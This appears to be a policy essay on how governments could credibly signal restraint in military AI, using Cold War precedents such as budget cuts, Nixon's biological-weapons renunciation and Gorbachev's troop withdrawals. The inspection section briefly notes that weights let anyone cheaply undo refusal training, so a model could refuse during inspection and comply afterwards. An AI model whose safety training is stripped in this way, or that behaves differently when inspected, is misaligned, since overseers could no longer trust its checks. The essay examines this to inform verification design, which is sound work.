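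The exchange continued for another year. In January 1965 Johnson wrote to the new Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both governments had reduced their budgets "without formal agreement" and ended the annual increases. *Message From President Johnson to Chairman Kosygin* gave a Defense Department figure of $47.9 billion, which he too compared with his own earlier request. Moscow had announced a further cut, to 12.8 billion roubles. Yet the CIA judged in *The Military Issue in Soviet Policy During 1965* (1966) that Soviet commanders had reason to be pleased with the year. New Zealand Press Association's *America Blamed For Rise In Soviet Arms* reported that by April 1966 Kosygin was blaming the American war in Vietnam for recent increases in Soviet defence spending.

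The two governments also tried mutual example with the material for nuclear bombs. In January 1964 Johnson announced a 25 percent cut in uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors. In April, by prior arrangement, he announced further cuts while Khrushchev and the British prime minister announced their own. A reactor closure is easier to observe than a cut in military spending, but nobody had agreed to inspections. The arms control agency doubted that Moscow kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. Washington then opened one of its closed reactors to international inspectors, and Moscow did not follow.

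### The 10 percent proposal and the UN reporting form

The Soviet Union made more than twenty proposals for cutting military budgets in the two decades after 1948. In September 1973 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each cut their military budgets by 10 percent from the 1973 level in the following financial year. A tenth of the savings would go to developing countries.

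Developing countries generally welcomed the plan. The British delegate, Sir Donald Maitland, dismissed it as "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity". China objected to equal percentages. A country that cut its spending from 100 to 90 would still spend ten times as much as one that cut from 10 to 9, and the weaker country might already have had too little to defend itself.

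Becker points out that limits on spending require more information from the other side than limits on missiles do, because satellites can't detect most spending. Moscow resisted giving that information. In 1964 its delegate called any discussion of controls before an agreement "a sheer waste of time", and the Soviet government would open its financial records to inspectors only as part of general disarmament. Western governments wanted to agree first on what counted as military spending.

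The General Assembly adopted the Soviet proposal on 7 December 1973, together with a Mexican one for a study by experts. The UN General Assembly's *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members* (1973) records the vote on the study as 93 to 2, with 26 abstentions. The cuts never happened, but according to the UN disarmament office's page *Military Expenditure*, the early proposals led in 1981 to a standard form on which governments can report their military spending. The form was originally meant to make cuts easier, but its aim gradually became transparency and trust.

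Reporting military spending to the United Nations is voluntary, and most governments don't do it. Governments submitted 66 reports in 2025, up from 58 in 2024 (UNODA, 2026). Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, put the highest number at 81, for spending in 2001. They found that the United States had last reported for 2015, Russia for 2020 and China for 2021, while Saudi Arabia had never reported. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists 62 governments. None of these four is among them, and eight of the 62 were small or unarmed states that reported spending nothing. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 percent of the world's military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026).

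The form would reveal little about AI even if they all used it. The full version has one row for basic and applied research and another for development and testing, but none for AI. Australia reported 825 million Australian dollars for development and testing in 2024, about 1.4 percent of its military spending, but a reader can't tell how much of this was for AI.

Governments share more budget information when it is kept from the public. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) must exchange military budgets confidentially each year, and 46 did so for 2022. The obligation may matter as much as the confidentiality, so this doesn't show that confidentiality alone would persuade the United States and China to join a similar exchange.

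### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive work, such as vaccines. Early in 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and the government turned part of its main biological weapons laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre.

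Unlike the cuts of 1963, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons ended an entire weapons programme. But his advisers thought the country could do without these weapons, because they were slow and unpredictable and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A rival could see that Fort Detrick had new tenants but could not easily rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere. Defensive research also uses many of the same germs and methods as weapons research.

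In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Moscow then built a much larger weapons programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and no Russian president admitted the military's responsibility until 1992.

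Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues in the Soviet programme had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that Washington may have encouraged this belief, because the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. A Senate inquiry also revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. A president can thus be sincere about restraint while other parts of the government contradict him, and a foreign intelligence service that discovers this has no reason to assume the contradiction is accidental.

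None of this shows that Moscow would have stopped if it had believed Nixon. Some Soviet officials may have seen a chance to get ahead. The United States still lost little by going first, because it no longer wanted the weapons, and the treaty made it harder for other countries to acquire them openly.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Long before Mikhail Gorbachev announced his one-sided troop cut, Khrushchev (1959), in *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev*, proposed to his colleagues that they remove 1 to 1.5 million men from the armed forces even if no other country did the same. He argued that missiles and nuclear weapons now protected the country, and that the cut would help the economy and raise Soviet prestige. A Western analyst who counted only soldiers could therefore have mistaken a shift toward nuclear weapons for a change in Soviet aims. Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million in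 1960 and suspended it the next year, during the Berlin crisis.

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, about a tenth of the total. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and equipment for crossing rivers. In all, Soviet forces in Europe would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The withdrawals were a stronger signal than a cut in troop numbers alone, because an army planning a surprise attack on Western Europe would need these units.

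In January 1989 Gorbachev announced a 14.2 percent cut in Soviet military spending, months before he disclosed what that spending was. The cut was therefore harder to judge than the withdrawal of Soviet tank divisions. Satellites could track the divisions, and Western journalists watched the first trains leave Hungary that April.

Washington was slow to respond. In the same month Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, said that the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. By May, Bush was proposing equal limits on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe. A treaty with inspections followed in November 1990. Gorbachev's cuts were only one reason, since he had also let communist governments across Eastern Europe fall in the meantime.

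Even these withdrawals were partly reversible. Before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. Western governments complained, but the move also put the equipment much farther from Western Europe.

### Five options for AI

A government that wants to show restraint in AI could report its spending, ban funding for a specific use, publish limits on what its military may do, let others inspect its data centres, or share the testing of its models.

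| Option | What a rival could see | Main cost to the sender | How the sender could reverse it | How easily an aggressive state could copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reporting of AI spending | Totals, without proof | Some secrecy | Skip a year | Easily, by leaving things out |
| Law forbidding funds for a named use | The law, and some breaches | The forbidden use | Pass another law | Fairly easily, if it can hide the use |
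| Published limits on military use | The text | Little, until the limits bind | Issue a new order | Easily |
| Inspected data centres | Sites, chips and perhaps what they do | Much secrecy and some delay | Expel the inspectors | With difficulty at declared sites |
| Shared testing of models | Results for the models supplied | Some secrecy | Withhold the next model | Fairly easily, by supplying a weaker model |

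The options that an aggressive state would find hardest to copy are also the ones that governments have tried least.

Governments could report AI spending by adding a few rows to the UN form, for instance for computing, software and staff, and stating whether each sum is planned, obligated or paid. The UNODA page describes training in which SIPRI's experts show officials how to fill in the current form from their governments' published budgets. Using published budgets makes figures easier to compare but reveals little new information. AI rows would require more than that, since even the Pentagon has no complete count of its own AI spending.

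Outsiders could catch some omissions where a second party keeps records. The American report on arms exports for 2022 listed deliveries of 44 combat aircraft, but Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public sources. Outsiders could likewise check a government's reported chip purchases against chipmakers' records. Salaries and software would be much harder to check.

**Funding prohibitions.** The best precedent concerns anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union declared a halt to testing them in 1983. In 1985, after an American fighter shot down a satellite in a test, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union didn't carry out any either. Each side could watch for the other's tests with its own radars. The Pentagon cancelled the weapon in 1988.

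Foreign governments would find it hard to detect violations of a ban on funding a particular use of AI. A missile that hits a satellite leaves debris in orbit, but a change to targeting software leaves nothing that a foreign radar could detect. Such a law would still bind officials who fear prosecution or an audit, and foreign analysts could read it. It would be a more credible signal from a country whose legislature and courts sometimes overrule the leader.

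In December 2024 Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The same Congress did not pass a stronger bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, that would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

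**Published limits and declarations**

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May. The Lima statement has no means of verification and covers only the decision to use the weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising human control over actions critical to *informing* that decision. Under the Lima wording, a country could let AI judge whether an attack was under way and then give its leader five minutes to respond.

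The statement is also little evidence of whether either country is aggressive, because even a leader bent on conquest would hardly want a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. It may still make an accident less likely, which both governments want.

Limits that a government sets for its own forces can change quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon reissued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Hegseth's January 2026 memo did not by itself repeal the directive, but it left foreign readers to guess whether American officers were following the directive or the memo.

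Patell and Guest suggest signaling restraint through model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers train models to follow. The United States could have its developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest regard this as one modest signal among several, because a developer could remove the passage later and training doesn't always work as intended.

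Wider declarations in late 2026 place few obligations on their signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States and China did not sign. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to hold governments to that deadline.

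Talks can be useful even when the resulting text is weak. Patell and Guest argue that regular meetings let a new government renew its predecessor's assurances. The meetings also give a government a chance to find out whether the other side believes its assurances, which Nixon's officials did not learn in time.

**Shared testing.** American and British government institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but they were allies examining commercial products. Rivals would be examining each other's most valuable secrets, and each would suspect that the other had withheld its best military model. Joint work on test methods would avoid part of this problem, because two governments can agree on how to measure whether a model obeys a shutdown order without exchanging models. It would also be a weaker signal of restraint, since an aggressive state needs good tests too.

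### What inspectors could check

No two rival governments inspect each other's AI data centres. Baker and colleagues (2025), a group that includes RAND researchers, describe six largely independent ways that rival governments might oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips without exposing its secrets. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government trying to cheat would have to defeat every approach in use, but some of the technology does not yet exist and some has never been tested against a determined attacker.

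Visitors with today's equipment could check some claims about a data centre quite well and others hardly at all.

| Claim | What inspectors could do now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| This site holds about 100,000 chips | Count them and compare the power supply and cooling | Little, if the host gives full access |
| The chips are not training a forbidden model | Read logs and question staff | Monitors that the host can't deceive and that don't reveal the model |
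| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Repeat some of the tests | A secure way to identify the model while it runs |
| There are no other large sites | Compare satellite images, power data and chip sales | Better ways to find small or disguised sites |

The first claim is about physical things, like the missiles and tanks that arms inspectors have counted for decades. The second and third are about software, which the host can alter after inspectors leave. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to design weapons during an inspection might therefore agree to design them a day later.

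The last claim is negative, and Harack and colleagues (2025), whom Patell and Guest cite, stress how hard such claims are to verify. Even after inspectors have found a thousand empty buildings, there could still be a hidden site that disproves the claim.

Chips that enforce limits themselves would help with the second claim. Patell and Guest discuss one design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could stop a chip from running work that breaks an agreed rule. Its designers think it may need "several years" of development. Older chips without it would remain in use for some time after that, so inspectors would have to account for them separately.

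A first agreement that relied on existing methods would probably have to limit the number of chips at declared military sites, much as earlier treaties limited missile launchers. It would leave the use of the chips largely unchecked. Because better chips raise a site's computing power even when the count stays the same, both governments would also need to weight each type of chip by its performance.

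### Does openness invite exploitation?

A government may refuse inspection because it has something sinister to hide or because it is weak. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a proposal to halt production of bomb material under inspection, saying that inspection might reveal the size of its stockpile and endanger its security. Its stockpile was much smaller than the American one. An American analyst who took the refusal as a sign of aggressive plans would have overlooked that even a peaceful Soviet government would have had this reason to refuse.

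The same could happen with AI. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, and an exact count might show Washington how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. American companies would fear that inspectors might steal designs worth billions of dollars. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that costly signals involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security. It adds that governments have to choose whether to reveal their abilities, how, and through which channels.

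Governments can reduce these dangers by exchanging figures privately, as the OSCE members do, or by allowing inspectors to report only whether a site is within an agreed limit. These measures protect designs better than they hide a state's weakness, since even a report of "well below the limit" is informative. The stronger side may therefore have to disclose first, or offer something in return, such as looser controls on some chips.

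A rival may also exploit a state's restraint, as the Soviet biological programme shows. A government can limit the damage by first giving up things it could do without even if the rival cheats, but such concessions are weak evidence of its intentions because it loses little by making them. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions was more convincing because his army had valued them, and it also left him with fewer means of holding Eastern Europe. Starting with a small step, as in Kydd's model, helps only if a state can observe how the other side responds.

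Some American critics would object to reassuring an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would do so for its own benefit, to make a preventive war less likely. They point out that the United States at times deliberately shaped its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Their reply works only if a rival is frightened enough that it might really start a preventive war. Otherwise, the case for major concessions is weaker, though minor ones that prevent accidents would still be worthwhile.

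### Announced investments as signals of resolve

Governments worried about looking weak also often announce large investments. In January 2025 President Trump hosted OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, starting immediately with $100 billion. Companies and their investors were to provide the money, but Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said at once that they didn't have it.

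The announcement cost almost nothing. The buildings are better evidence of resolve, because their owners can't recover most of the money they spent on concrete, power lines and chips if they change their minds.

Such projects also make promises of restraint harder to believe. A president who endorses $500 billion of planned computing power and promises to limit military AI may be sincere about both, since the data centres could serve hospitals and offices. To make the promise credible, Washington would have to let Beijing check some of what the data centres are used for, and no government has yet agreed to such checks.
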